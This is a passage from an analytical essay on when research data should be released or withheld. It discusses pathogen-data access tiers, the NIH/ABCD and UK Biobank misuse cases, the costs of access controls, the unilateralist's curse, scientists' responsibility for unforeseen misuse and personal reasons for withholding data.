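The strictest common arrangement is a trusted research environment. Researchers send their programs to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff check the results before letting them out. The researchers never receive a copy of the data, so the archive can end their access at any time, which it could not do after releasing the data.

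Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, proposed tiers for data about dangerous microbes. They were concerned that AI models trained on biological data might help somebody design a more dangerous virus. There is some early evidence that the data matters, because models whose developers left out data on certain viruses did worse on tests involving those viruses.

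The proposed tiers, called Biosecurity Data Levels, are numbered from 0 to 4. Level 0 would cover the vast majority of biological data and have no restrictions. Levels 1 to 4 would range from general data about viruses to data on what would make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous. At level 1, the archive would log who used the data and limit how much each person could download. Level 2 would add identity checks, and at levels 3 and 4 approved users would work inside a trusted research environment. The rules would apply only to newly created data.

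Some of these measures don't require anyone to foresee a particular misuse. An archive can notice that a user has suddenly downloaded far more than usual, or from an unexpected country, without knowing why. It can plant decoy records that no honest project would need, or hide a different mark in each copy to trace a leak back to its source.

Someone still has to decide which data goes into which level. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older US rules as vague for asking scientists what outcomes they "reasonably anticipated", yet their own levels are defined by what experts reasonably anticipate an AI system could learn. They want an independent board to turn the definitions into clear technical rules and revise them often. But data whose danger the board had not recognised would stay in level 0, where monitoring is optional. Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge that the levels assume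 some kinds of data are much more useful than others for building dangerous models, and that they would need to revise the levels if models came to need less of that data.

### When approved users lie

NIH, the US health research agency, has long controlled access to human genetic data, so its record shows how well such controls work. Its collections include data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which has followed more than 11,000 American children with brain scans, tests and DNA samples. Applicants must hold a senior research post, get their institution's authorisation and explain what they plan to do. NIH also discourages research that could stigmatise groups.

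McIntire (2026) reports in *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for 'Race Science'* that a group of researchers got around these rules through Bryan Pesta, then a management professor at Cleveland State University. In 2018 Pesta asked NIH for data from a separate study of about 9,500 children in Philadelphia, saying he was studying differences between boys and girls. Emails from a later lawsuit show that a collaborator had called this "a sneaky way" to get data for comparing the intelligence of races. In 2019 the group published a paper that attributed differences in intelligence between races partly to genes.

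A month later, NIH ordered Pesta to stop work on the Philadelphia data and began an investigation. About a year after that, with the investigation still open, it approved his request for the ABCD data. NIH did not answer when McIntire asked why. The group then used the children's data in at least 16 papers, which mainstream geneticists have rejected as biased and unscientific. Posts based on the papers have reached millions of people on social media.

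In 2021 NIH suspended Pesta for three years, the most severe penalty it had ever imposed, and Cleveland State dismissed him the next year. He denies misleading NIH and defends his research. A federal judge ruled that the university had fired him for misconduct with restricted data, and an appeals court agreed. Pesta told investigators that he had destroyed the data, but couldn't say for certain whether a collaborator had kept a copy.

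NIH had foreseen this misuse and had a rule against it. The group disguised its purpose because it expected the rule to block an honest request. Reviewers who judge a project by its description can be fooled by a false one, however many harms they have imagined. A trusted research environment might have helped, since its logs could have shown that a project supposedly about boys and girls was calculating each child's ancestry. Differential privacy would have done little, because the papers made claims about groups rather than individuals.

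NIH told McIntire that it now requires users of the ABCD data to complete training and pass a test on responsible use. It also said it had fixed the weakness that let a researcher in China obtain the same data in 2024 by pretending to work at an American university. Training helps people who would otherwise make mistakes, but someone who intends to lie can pass a test as easily as anyone else.

The study's leaders decided not to tell the families because they feared the news would do more harm than good. Several families who heard it from McIntire said they would never have joined if they had known the data could be used this way.

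McIntire counted at least 63 occasions since 2007 when NIH improperly released data from its 28 human genomic repositories, or researchers used the data without approval or left it open to theft. NIH replied that it had approved more than 92,000 requests in that time. These figures suggest about one known incident for every 1,460 approvals, but the Government Accountability Office, a federal watchdog, reported in 2025 that NIH lacked the resources to monitor all the downloads properly and "may be missing violations that go unreported by researchers".

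The controls did help, because the group needed a professor willing to apply for the data, and NIH could punish him afterwards. If the files had been open, anyone could have used them at once without breaking a rule. British authorities also refused one of Pesta's collaborators access to the country's main store of genetic data because he was not a genuine researcher. But controls last only as long as the people running them choose to keep them. Early in 2025 NIH removed skin colour, ancestry and ethnicity from its description of stigmatising research for one large genetic database.

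### Half a million volunteers

UK Biobank holds health records, genetic data and lifestyle details from 500,000 British volunteers. When it opened to researchers in 2012, it sent approved teams copies of the data without names or addresses, under a contract that required them to delete the files when their projects ended.

Scientific journals often ask researchers to post the computer code behind a paper, and several researchers accidentally posted UK Biobank participants' records along with it, mostly on the code-sharing site GitHub. Rocher and Morley report in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that UK Biobank had to issue at least 80 legal notices to get such records removed. One file listed millions of hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people.

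UK Biobank had reasons to expect careless users, but it could not easily have guessed that journals' efforts to make science more open would expose the volunteers' records.

In March 2026 the *Guardian* found one volunteer's record using only her month and year of birth and the details of a major operation, according to The Next Web's *UK Biobank's 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba*. UK Biobank's chief executive, Collins (2026), replied that she had chosen to give the newspaper those details and that UK Biobank had no evidence of anyone being identified against their will. He said it had introduced compulsory training, a tool for checking code before publication and a daily search for exposed records.

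The volunteer did cooperate, as Collins says, but that doesn't show an attacker would need her cooperation, since plenty of people mention a birthday or an operation to friends or online. Rocher and Morley point out that records in such datasets are often unique, and that removing names therefore doesn't determine how much protection data needs under UK law.

A month later somebody in China anonymously warned UK Biobank that volunteers' data was for sale on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff looked through more than 160 listings. Most offered either help with analysis or figures that were already public, but three seemed to offer volunteers' records. Alibaba removed them, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data.

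An oversight committee's report for UK Biobank (2026) describes three cases in which volunteers' data were listed for sale. In two, people who were not registered on a project had used a colleague's account, according to the hospitals concerned, and then offered the data for sale themselves. The third case is still unexplained. The data consisted of tables, including health records. Early news reports had instead said that three research institutions listed the volunteers' genomes, but UK Biobank had never allowed anyone to download whole genomes.

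By then UK Biobank was running a platform much like a trusted research environment. In 2024 it had blocked users from downloading its original files, but it still let them download their own results, and nobody checked whether those results contained participants' records. The committee believes the people involved altered the data and downloaded it as if it were results. A researcher could in principle also take records out inside an AI model, because a model trained on them may memorise some of them. The committee wants UK Biobank to study that risk urgently.

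Tracing was more successful. Staff compared the coded identifiers in a seller's screenshot with UK Biobank's files and found which project had received them. In the unexplained case, however, the screenshot pointed to one hospital's project, but the dataset that hospital obtained from the seller pointed to a different hospital's project.

The independent expert who advised the committee said UK Biobank might never have known about the sale without the tip-off, since its monitoring had missed the listings. The committee admitted that UK Biobank had been too slow to police how researchers used the data, and Collins (2026) apologised to the volunteers "unreservedly". About 1,500 institutions had been allowed to download data before the 2024 change, and about 700 had not confirmed deleting theirs. The campaign group medConfidential complained in *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again* that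 the report left out how many users had downloaded data and what they had taken.

Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues from this case that institutions should keep overseeing how researchers use data after granting access, because reviewing applicants beforehand is not enough. That fits both the American and British failures, since the people who caused them had already passed a review or were using the account of somebody who had. *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (2026), a letter in *Nature*, adds that remote analysis can't fully prevent misuse by authorised users, and calls for real-time auditing and penalties agreed between countries.

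The committee also recommended outside research into re-identification risk that accounts for new AI models, and listed differential privacy among the protections to study. It found little hard evidence on the subject despite a large literature.

### What the controls cost

Stricter rules have already slowed research. *ATTENTION*, a University of Michigan staff notice, explains that since January 2025, researchers who use NIH's controlled genomic data have had to confirm that their institution's computers meet a demanding federal security standard. Andrew Lynn, a neuroscientist at the University of Louisville, wanted only brain scans and questionnaires from the ABCD study, but the study applied the standard to all its data, and his university had no suitable servers. *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research* (Michelman, 2026) reports that Lynn's group lost access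 for two months before finding a limited, temporary solution, and that his output has slowed while he is working towards a permanent post.

The standard would have made it harder for Pesta to analyse children's data on a computer at home, as he did with the Philadelphia files, but it would not have revealed what he was looking for. Lynn paid for a control aimed mostly at theft, and the most damaging known misuse of the ABCD data did not begin with theft.

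NIH has also drafted a policy that would put 11 types of data under controlled access, including ordinary details such as height and weight. FABBS (2026), a federation of behavioural and brain science associations, objected that the draft is too broad and treats every type alike, regardless of the privacy risk. Bloomfield and colleagues note that NIH's committees can take months to consider a request for genetic data, and that scientists have found some decisions arbitrary and almost impossible to appeal. They propose guaranteeing a quick answer and an appeal to a neutral body.

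UK Biobank's reaction to the sale was more disruptive. On 23 April 2026 it closed its platform, stopped every running analysis and emailed 28,582 researchers. At first it expected to reopen in early May. Users wrote back about threatened thesis deadlines and missed conferences. If only a tenth of the researchers it emailed lost a month's work each, they lost about 240 years of work in total.

Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, describes a plan to reopen the platform in stages from September and give every project six more months. At first, users would not be able to take out any results. Later in the year, staff would check a limited number by hand, and an automatic system would follow in early 2027. Checking every result by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. In mid-September, researchers were still asking when they could log in. The University of Manchester's invitation to its researchers,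 *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), describes the reopening as still under way in December.

It is hard to compare these costs with the harm that controls prevent. Nobody knows of a volunteer who was hurt by the sale listings, but by late May, 158 of the roughly 425,000 volunteers whom UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were leaving. Trust can fall much further. Rocher and Morley recall that England abandoned a planned national database of patients' records in 2016 after 1.5 million people had opted out. A study loses scientific value when its volunteers leave, so some of the spending on security protects the research itself.

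Delay does the most harm in an emergency. Turner (2026) asks in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* what would have happened if the Biosecurity Data Levels had existed in January 2020. Scientists published the new virus's genome on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus entered human cells. Companies were using the results to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Turner thinks much of that work would have fallen into the top two levels.

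Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. Turner admires the proposal but replies that this exception would be hardest to use when it mattered most, because a panel would have to recognise the emergency before anyone knew how large it was. One solution would be to keep data on a newly discovered human virus open until the board decided to restrict it. But the data would then be open when the virus is new, nobody is immune and the case for secrecy may be at its strongest. Turner's objection seems to me more a reason to settle the emergency rule before the next outbreak than to reject the proposed levels.

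### Which harms would controls stop?

In the worked example for the electricity file, controlled access kept 80 per cent of the benefit and let through 30 per cent of the harm. With the same benefit, it would still be better than full release if it stopped more than about 43 per cent of the harm. Whether it could do that depends on who would misuse the readings. Few burglars would apply to a university archive and submit a research plan, so even a modest check would probably stop most of them. An insurer with a friendly academic partner might pass the same check, much as Pesta did. If most of the residual harm came from applicants like that, controlled access could hinder the engineers a lot while preventing little harm.

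She could release different parts of her data in different ways. She could publish the typical-day averages for everyone, with the small amount of noise that differential privacy requires, and many engineers might need nothing more. She could then put the hourly series in an archive that lets approved users analyse it on the archive's computers and checks what they take out. She couldn't run such a system alone, so it would be sensible to choose an archive that already has one. Before depositing the file, she should ask how long applications take, because engineers planning next year's power lines can't wait months.

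## Who should decide, and who is responsible for what nobody foresaw?

So far the electricity researcher has been the only person who could release her readings. But often several groups hold much the same data, and a release by any one of them makes it public. Suppose ten groups hold the same dangerous dataset and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten get it right is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, so there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one group releases the data.

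When any one of several research groups can release data alone, the most optimistic group in effect decides for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) called this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If each of N groups independently has a chance p of wrongly deciding to release, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 5 per cent, that chance is 40 per cent for ten groups and 64 per cent for twenty. To reduce it to 5 per cent for ten groups, each would have to be wrong only about once in 200 such decisions.

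In the model that Bostrom and colleagues used, everyone wants what is best for society, and their estimates of an action's value are as likely to be too low as too high. Even so, if the true value is −1 and a typical error is 1, a single person would wrongly think the action worthwhile about 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one of them does is about 50 per cent. The average of their estimates would probably be close to the truth, but the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts.

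Their clearest historical example is also a case of unforeseen harm. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying that a few of them "could do little harm". Many others could have brought in rabbits, but there were virtually none in the wild at the time. Austin's rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The 40 per cent figure depends on the groups making mistakes independently. If all ten had the same training and were wrong about the same files, the chance of a wrongful release would be only 5 per cent, but no group would learn anything by asking the others. Groups with different backgrounds are more likely to include one that makes a mistake, but also another that could have warned the first.

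### Acting as a group

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a principle of conformity, under which people who could each act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough that the group acts neither too often nor too rarely. They described three ways to follow it.

When several groups could each release the same data, the simplest safeguard is for them to share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. If they can't, each can correct its own estimate of the net benefit of release. A group's decision matters most when nobody else is going to release the data, so it should ask what it would think of the file if every other group had examined it and decided against release. In one version of a model of this problem, four people who reason this way should each act only if their estimate is above zero by at least the size of a typical error. On this reasoning, a group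 should be more cautious when others could also publish the data.

The last way is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide, or in their words, "comply in action, defy in thought". A law, a journal's review procedure or a majority vote could settle the matter. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because tall people are no more optimistic than anyone else. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, and in February 1975 scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in California.

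Voting has a weakness when most people have not thought of the harm. In the example, a majority of the ten groups would wrongly approve the release only about three times in a million. But if only one group had talked to a burglary detective, the only group that knew about the danger would be outvoted nine to one. The groups should therefore exchange reasons before they vote, and one group that can describe a harm should count for more than nine that can't think of any.

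Conformity can also do harm if the group is already too cautious. Suppose a release would do good, but each of the ten groups is 80 per cent likely to refuse, perhaps because a scandal would hurt it more than a success would help. If each decides alone, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one releases the data. If they follow a majority vote, the chance of release is less than 1 per cent.

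Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably opposed leaking them, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. One reply is that outsiders should have had a vote too, and many of them would have wanted to know. Another is that people may remember unilateral action more readily when it turned out well. But Bostrom and colleagues accept that deferring to the group makes things worse where people are already too reluctant to act alone. They suspect this reluctance is weak in modern science, which rewards people for being first.

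The curse can also prevent a release that would do good. If ten partners jointly own a dataset and all must agree to release it, a single pessimist can block it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, adds that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument but thought that institutions often deal with the problem already. In his example, a scientist whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later testing exists to catch such dangers. He thought the curse matters most when the chance of disaster is small, the technology is new or regulation is weak. Open data fits this description fairly well, because once a file is public, people can download it without any further stage of testing.

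### The cost of deciding in secret

Groups can't always share their reasons freely because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, spreading the information may be the act in dispute. A few trusted people could discuss it in private and decide, but then hardly anyone could check their judgement.

Some people who work on pandemic prevention within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, have complained that even senior specialists disagree about which information is too dangerous to discuss and have little time to explain their views. Junior researchers therefore defer to them without knowing their reasons and concentrate on the few projects that everybody regards as safe to talk about. When they propose a policy, they can't fully justify it to outsiders, some of whom become suspicious. For example, stockpiling powered respirators for 1 per cent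 of the world's population would cost about $40 billion at $500 each, and a government would reasonably want to know exactly what threat the money was for.

These are impressions from one small community, and nobody seems to have measured whether its decisions are worse as a result. A funder in the field replied that much of the silence has other causes, such as lack of time and relations with donors. Still, the complaint fits the general argument about searches, because if eight junior members repeat the opinions of two senior ones, ten people have approved the release but only two have looked for misuses.

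Secrecy should therefore cover as little as possible. The critics suggested a written guide to what is dangerous to share, someone newcomers could ask, and a private forum where members could disagree. The electricity researcher needs none of these and can publish her reasons in full, since a burglar would learn nothing new from them.

### What a scientist should have foreseen

If somebody misuses the readings, the researcher helped to cause the harm, since it would not have happened without her file, but so did the company that made the meters. At a panel on dual use reported by the Samuel Neaman Institute (2025), an Israeli policy institute, the philosopher David Enoch argued that researchers are always part of long chains of causes, so playing a part in one is not enough to make them responsible, and that it matters whether they could have foreseen the consequences.

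In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, Heather Douglas (2003) applies the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between recklessness and negligence to scientists. A reckless person knowingly creates an unreasonable risk, while a negligent person creates one without knowing it but should have known. A farmer who sets fire to a dry field without thinking about how to control the fire is negligent. If he knows that it may spread and lights it anyway, he is reckless.

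A researcher who never considered that burglars might use her data may be negligent. She may also be negligent if she considered the risk but dismissed it after a hasty look, since Feinberg counted careless misjudgement as negligence. She is reckless only if she recognised an unjustified risk and released the data anyway. If the misuse depended on a method that nobody had yet invented, she is neither negligent nor reckless.

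Courts often decide what someone should have known by asking what a reasonable person would have foreseen. Heather Douglas thought this standard might be easier to apply to scientists than to other people, because scientists belong to close communities that constantly discuss the implications of their work. That may be true of errors and accidents in the laboratory, but the standard works less well for misuse, because everyone in a field may miss the same risk. A researcher who did not foresee burglary is not negligent if the standard is what other grid engineers would have thought of, but she probably is if it is what a reasonable person would have done, because a reasonable person would have asked somebody outside the field.

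Common practice among scientists is also a poor guide to what they ought to do. *Unmet Expectations* (Greene, Relman and Palmer, 2025) analysed survey responses from 127 life scientists at a leading American university. Some reported how often a typical scientist in their field should consider the risk that somebody would deliberately misuse biological agents from a laboratory, and how often they considered it themselves. Only one of the 24 junior researchers and staff who answered met their own standard, as did only one of the seven professors, though both groups were small. Of those asked about the release of dangerous information, 93 per cent at least slightly agreed that they had an unofficial responsibility to consider it, but only 7 per cent of participants had received any training on it.

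### Can scientists leave the consequences to others?

Some scientists would reject this approach. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1947 that understanding nature is so demanding that scientists can accept no handicaps. Heather Douglas replied that nobody values knowledge above everything else, or we would let scientists test chemicals on our children. Thomas Douglas calls the view that scientists needn't assess how people will use their work "scientific isolationism". In *Uncertainties and uncertain risks of emerging biotechnology applications*, a paper about a series of workshops, one participant reported that some biotechnologists still don't see such assessment as their job.

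He thinks the best argument for isolationism is the division of moral labour. A defence lawyer can concentrate on her client because other people are responsible for making the trial fair. Scientists might likewise pursue knowledge while a specialist agency assesses its uses. This would avoid duplicated work and give each task to the people best able to do it.

But the arrangement works only if the agency exists and does its job, which isn't the case for most research. Even with a working agency, he thinks, scientists should make at least a cursory check where there is a clear and severe risk of misuse, because such cases are rare and the check takes little effort. This is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't cover harms nobody has noticed. The electricity researcher saw no clear risk, so this rule gave her no reason to look for one. She needs a reason to search that doesn't depend on what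 the search will find. One such reason is that her file records the daily lives of identifiable kinds of people in their homes.

Lev and Keren (2025), in *Addressing the risks of dual use research*, argue that scientists should share responsibility for misuse with people who can carry out a more complete and impartial analysis. They reject both the view that scientists have no responsibility and the view that scientists alone are responsible. They argue that the precautionary principle gives scientists too little guidance, and that scientists who weigh risks and benefits themselves are prone to error because of their biases and limited knowledge.

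Ehni (2008), in *Dual use and the ethical responsibility of scientists*, compared a scientist to someone who leaves a pile of stones lying about. This is usually harmless, but it may be negligent if that person should have known that people nearby were looking for stones to throw through windows. Scientists know their research, but public authorities are more likely to know who might misuse it. Ehni therefore wanted scientists and governments to run a joint body that would relieve individual scientists of most of the burden.

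Heather Douglas argued that scientists would lose their independence if they handed over responsibility completely, because they make choices with possible consequences throughout a project and outsiders would have to supervise every one. Scientists may also be the only people able to see a danger. Before the first atomic bomb test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, a possibility that an outside committee would probably not have raised. Hans Bethe worked out that it could not happen.

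Her objection is weaker for the release of a dataset. Release is usually a single decision near the end of a project, so an outsider can review it without supervising months of research. The researcher would still have to explain what the data can show, because a detective can't be expected to know that hourly readings might reveal when somebody gets up at night.

Bryn Williams-Jones argues in Impact Ethics that focusing on researchers' intentions misses how risks arise. Data moves between settings, and other people combine and adapt it in ways its makers can't control. He would ask who could notice a risk at each stage and whether they have the means to act on it. For the electricity file, the archive might notice an odd pattern of downloads, and an insurance regulator might notice unexplained premiums.

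When responsibility is shared widely, everyone may rely on someone else. *Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern* (2026) describes an imaginary virologist who tells her university's committee about the risks of her project. The committee is short of time and approves it without consulting an expert, and she takes the approval as a sign that she had worried too much. A journal then publishes the results without raising concerns. The paper argues that, in reality, few if any of the groups responsible for such research are doing their part.

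### A careful search that failed

Suppose the electricity researcher did everything well. She asked a burglary detective, an insurance analyst and someone who helps people escape violent partners to look separately for misuses, gave them enough time and wrote down what they considered. They found nothing that seemed serious, so she released the file. Eight years later, an insurer used a new method to find early signs of dementia in the readings and quietly raised the premiums of the people affected.

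An isolationist would not blame her, but would not have blamed her for skipping the search either. Heather Douglas's account does distinguish between searching and not searching. The researcher was not reckless, because she knew of no unreasonable risk, and she was not negligent, because she could not reasonably have foreseen the method. Under Lev and Keren's approach, it would also count in her favour that she didn't rely on her own judgement. The insurer is the one that did wrong, but following Williams-Jones, we might also ask why nobody noticed for so long what it was doing.

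In *Agent regret and the moral responsibility for the misuse of research results*, Heinrichs and Ergin Aslan (2025) argue that if researchers and committees have tried with due diligence to predict and reduce misuse, their only remaining responsibility afterwards is to show agent regret. The term comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would not blame the driver, but we would think something was wrong with him if he felt no worse about it than a bystander.

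This suggests that blame should depend on how well researchers searched for possible misuses. Two researchers might search equally well and release equally risky files, and an insurer might exploit only one of the files. Blaming only the researcher who released that file would punish her for the insurer's choice. It would also give researchers a strong reason to withhold everything, because they would answer for the harm while others received most of the benefit.

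The outcome is still evidence of how well the researcher searched. Suppose, as with the location records, that her search was equally likely to have been good, with a 90 per cent chance of finding a serious misuse, or poor, with a 10 per cent chance. If we then learn that she missed one, the probability that her search was poor rises from 50 to 90 per cent, which is a good reason to investigate how she searched. But the calculation applies only to a misuse that a good search could have found at the time. The insurer's method did not exist then, so its discovery is almost no evidence about her search.

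People are bad at telling these cases apart afterwards. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. An investigator who has read about the insurer will probably find the danger obvious. A fairer test would be to give the file to several qualified people who haven't heard what happened and ask them to look for possible misuses with only the methods available when it was released. If most of them quickly found the misuse that occurred, the original search was probably poor.

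### When she may stop looking

If blame depends on how carefully researchers looked for possible misuses, a nervous researcher could always look a little longer. Ehni treats the duties to prevent misuse as what Kant called imperfect duties. Like the duty to help others, we must take them seriously, but they leave us some choice about when and how much to do. Heather Douglas (2014), in *The moral terrain of science*, similarly separates the minimum we can demand of scientists from the ideals they might aim for.

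We can estimate where to set the minimum by calculating how much harm the next search would prevent. After the casual search, the electricity file had about an 8.2 per cent chance of a serious misuse, and misused files in the earlier example did 600 units of harm on average. A detective who would find 60 per cent of the misuses the researcher had overlooked would have about a 4.9 per cent chance of finding one in time, which would prevent about 29 units of harm on average. The colleague down the corridor, who would find only 5 per cent, would prevent about 2.5 units. For the soil measurements, which had a 0.08 per cent chance of a misuse after a casual search, even an outsider as good as the detective would prevent only about 0.3 units.

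On these invented figures, the electricity researcher should ask the detective and probably needn't bother with the colleague, while the soil scientist can reasonably stop after a casual search. The duty is larger for files that could do more harm, and it ends when another search would cost more than the harm it is likely to prevent. A researcher usually can't work out these numbers exactly, but she can tell whether the next person on her list would notice different things from the people she has already asked. If she can't afford to consult anyone, the funder that required her to share the data should pay.

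She still has duties after she stops searching. If she learned what the insurer was doing, she should ask the archive to withdraw the file, report the insurer to the regulator and tell the families, even though copies would still circulate. The leaders of the ABCD Study chose not to tell families about the misuse of their children's data, so families who never heard of it could not consider it when deciding whether to stay in the study.

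## When may data be withheld for reputational or personal reasons?

The leaders of the ABCD Study said they kept quiet to spare the families harm, but their silence also spared the study some embarrassment. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered, and perhaps the leaders couldn't either. The electricity researcher could also have mixed motives. She worries about burglars, but she may also want to finish a second paper before anyone else sees the readings, or suspect that a careful reader would find a mistake in her first. If she withholds the file and mentions only burglary, nobody will ask about the mistake.

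Researchers who refuse to share data often have one or more of six personal or reputational reasons. The table shows whom each reason mainly protects and how much withholding it can justify.

| Reason | Whom it mainly protects | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Fear that others will find errors | The researcher | At most, a short delay while she corrects them publicly |
| Wanting first use of the data | The researcher and her students | A delay with a fixed end |
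| The work of preparing the file | The researcher and whoever benefits from her other work | Waiting until somebody pays for the work or offers to do it |
| Harassment | The researcher, her family and her colleagues | Sharing through an archive, or withholding while a serious threat lasts |
| Association with an offensive use | The researcher and her institution | A public statement rejecting the use |
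| Loyalty to participants | The participants | Whatever she promised them |

A researcher can have good reasons to withhold data for her own sake. Harassment hurts her as much as it would anyone else. If documenting the data takes three weeks, she can't spend that time on other research, which may be worth more. And if anyone could publish from her data the day she finished collecting it, fewer people would spend years collecting such data. A doctoral student whose thesis depends on the data has even more to lose if someone else publishes first.

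A researcher's fear that others will find her mistakes does not justify withholding data, because withholding it can harm the people who rely on her results. If engineers put a power line in the wrong place because of her mistake, they can't be expected to accept that to protect her reputation. Readers also trust a paper partly because other people could have checked its data for errors.

Researchers who fear being associated with an offensive use of their data are usually worried about both harm to other people and their own embarrassment. When Bryan Pesta's group used the ABCD data to make claims about race and intelligence, the harm to the children and to the groups described was the kind that should be weighed in any decision about release. The embarrassment of the scientists who collected the data matters much less, unless it drives volunteers away.

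Loyalty to participants is a weaker reason to withhold data than it sounds, because researchers sometimes claim to speak for participants they haven't asked. Some people join a study because they want as many scientists as possible to use their data.

### What happens when people ask

Eric Campbell and his colleagues surveyed scientists at the 100 American universities with the most NIH funding about sharing. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002), 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists replied. Of the geneticists who had asked other academics for information, data or materials behind a published paper, 47 per cent had been refused at least once in three years. Only about one request in ten failed, but 28 per cent of the geneticists said a refusal had prevented them from confirming published work.

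Campbell's team also asked geneticists who had deliberately withheld data why they had done so. Eighty per cent said producing the data would have taken too much effort, 64 per cent were protecting a student's or junior colleague's chance to publish, and 53 per cent were protecting their own. They worried little about commercial value, according to KevinMD (2011), a medical blog. These reasons are self-reported, and few scientists would admit in a survey that they were afraid of being wrong.

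Withholding data to protect one student can also harm another. *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists* reports a 2003 survey of 1,077 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, 23 per cent of whom had asked for data, materials or programs and been refused.

Jelte Wicherts and his colleagues tested whether researchers withhold data to protect their reputations, a motive people don't admit to. In 2005 they had asked for the data behind 141 psychology papers. Every author had signed an agreement to share it for checking, but 73 per cent did not. *Willingness to Share Research Data* (Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar, 2011) looked closely at 49 of the papers, from two journals. Researchers had shared some data for 21 of them. For thirteen they had never replied, for three they had refused because they had lost the data or had no time, and for twelve they had promised to send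 it later but still hadn't six years on.

The team recalculated 1,148 results that the papers described as statistically significant, meaning unlikely to arise by chance if there were no real effect. They found 49 that didn't match the paper's own figures. The 28 papers without shared data contained about half of the results but 36 of the 49 mismatches. Seven papers reported a result as significant when it was not, and all seven were among those 28. If errors were unrelated to sharing, the chance of this would be about 1.4 per cent.

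This is suggestive, but it doesn't prove the authors were hiding anything. Careful researchers may both make fewer mistakes and keep their files in better order. Wicherts and colleagues mention a survey in which only a third of 192 Dutch psychologists said they archived their data, so "too much effort" may often be a true explanation, though the effort is partly the researcher's own fault. Three quarters of the papers without shared data had no error this serious, so a refusal is weak evidence against any particular author.

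Nuijten, Borghuis and colleagues, in *Journal Data Sharing Policies and Statistical Reporting Inconsistencies in Psychology*, made three further comparisons and found no overall relation between data sharing and reporting errors. They compared journals with different policies, and papers with and without public data, whereas Wicherts had written to authors privately. Both results could be right, since someone who posts data at a journal's request has not had to decide how to answer a possible critic. Nuijten's team also found that journal policies were very effective at getting people to share.

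Researchers who promise to share data on request often don't. In 2022 Mirko Gabelica and two colleagues reported that they had requested the data behind almost 1,800 biomedical papers that made this offer. Only about 7 per cent of the requests produced the data, and the rest were declined or went unanswered. Some researchers who declined said they had no consent or ethical approval to share. That is a good reason, but it presumably already applied when they made the offer.

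### Concern for others

Scientists also hold findings back because they fear what other people will do with them. Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, argue that scientists who suppress research mostly want to protect themselves, their colleagues or vulnerable groups. They define censorship as obstructing ideas for reasons other than poor quality, and include self-censorship. Refusing to release a dataset would fit this definition if the aim was to stop people from reaching a particular conclusion.

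They cite a survey of academics at American colleges and universities in which 25 per cent said they were very or extremely likely to censor themselves in academic publications, and 34 per cent said that peers had pressed them to avoid controversial research. The survey also found that 91 per cent were at least somewhat likely to censor themselves in publications, meetings, presentations or on social media. That figure is less alarming than it looks, because it includes anyone who might hesitate before posting online.

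In another survey, of 468 American psychology professors, those who believed a taboo conclusion was true were more likely to keep quiet about it. If that is typical, psychologists' public statements are a misleading guide to what they think, and a researcher deciding whether to release data on such a subject may not know how many of her colleagues privately agree with her.

Clark and colleagues also report that a free-speech organisation, which employs three of them, recorded 64 cases of scholars targeting their peers' research, nearly all over concerns about harm. The organisation is an advocacy group, so its list probably isn't a representative sample. Clark and colleagues' paper is an overview of other people's surveys, and they admit that legitimate rejection of a paper is hard to tell apart from censorship.

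Many scientists who cite harm as a reason to withhold data seem sincere, but their estimates of that harm may still be wrong. In Clark's earlier experiments, members of the public overestimated harmful reactions to research. A scientist who suppresses an unpopular finding may protect both a vulnerable group and her own career, and she will naturally prefer to think about the group.

### The PACE trial

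One long dispute over data depended on whether such claims of harm were true. The PACE trial, which cost about £5 million of public money, tested treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, also known as myalgic encephalomyelitis or ME. Its investigators randomly assigned 641 patients to specialist medical care, either alone or with one of three therapies. In 2011 they reported in the *Lancet* that two of the therapies were moderately effective. These were cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that tries to change unhelpful thoughts and habits, and graded exercise, in which patients gradually increase their activity. Many patients believed that exercise made them worse, and some thought the investigators had analysed the results too generously.

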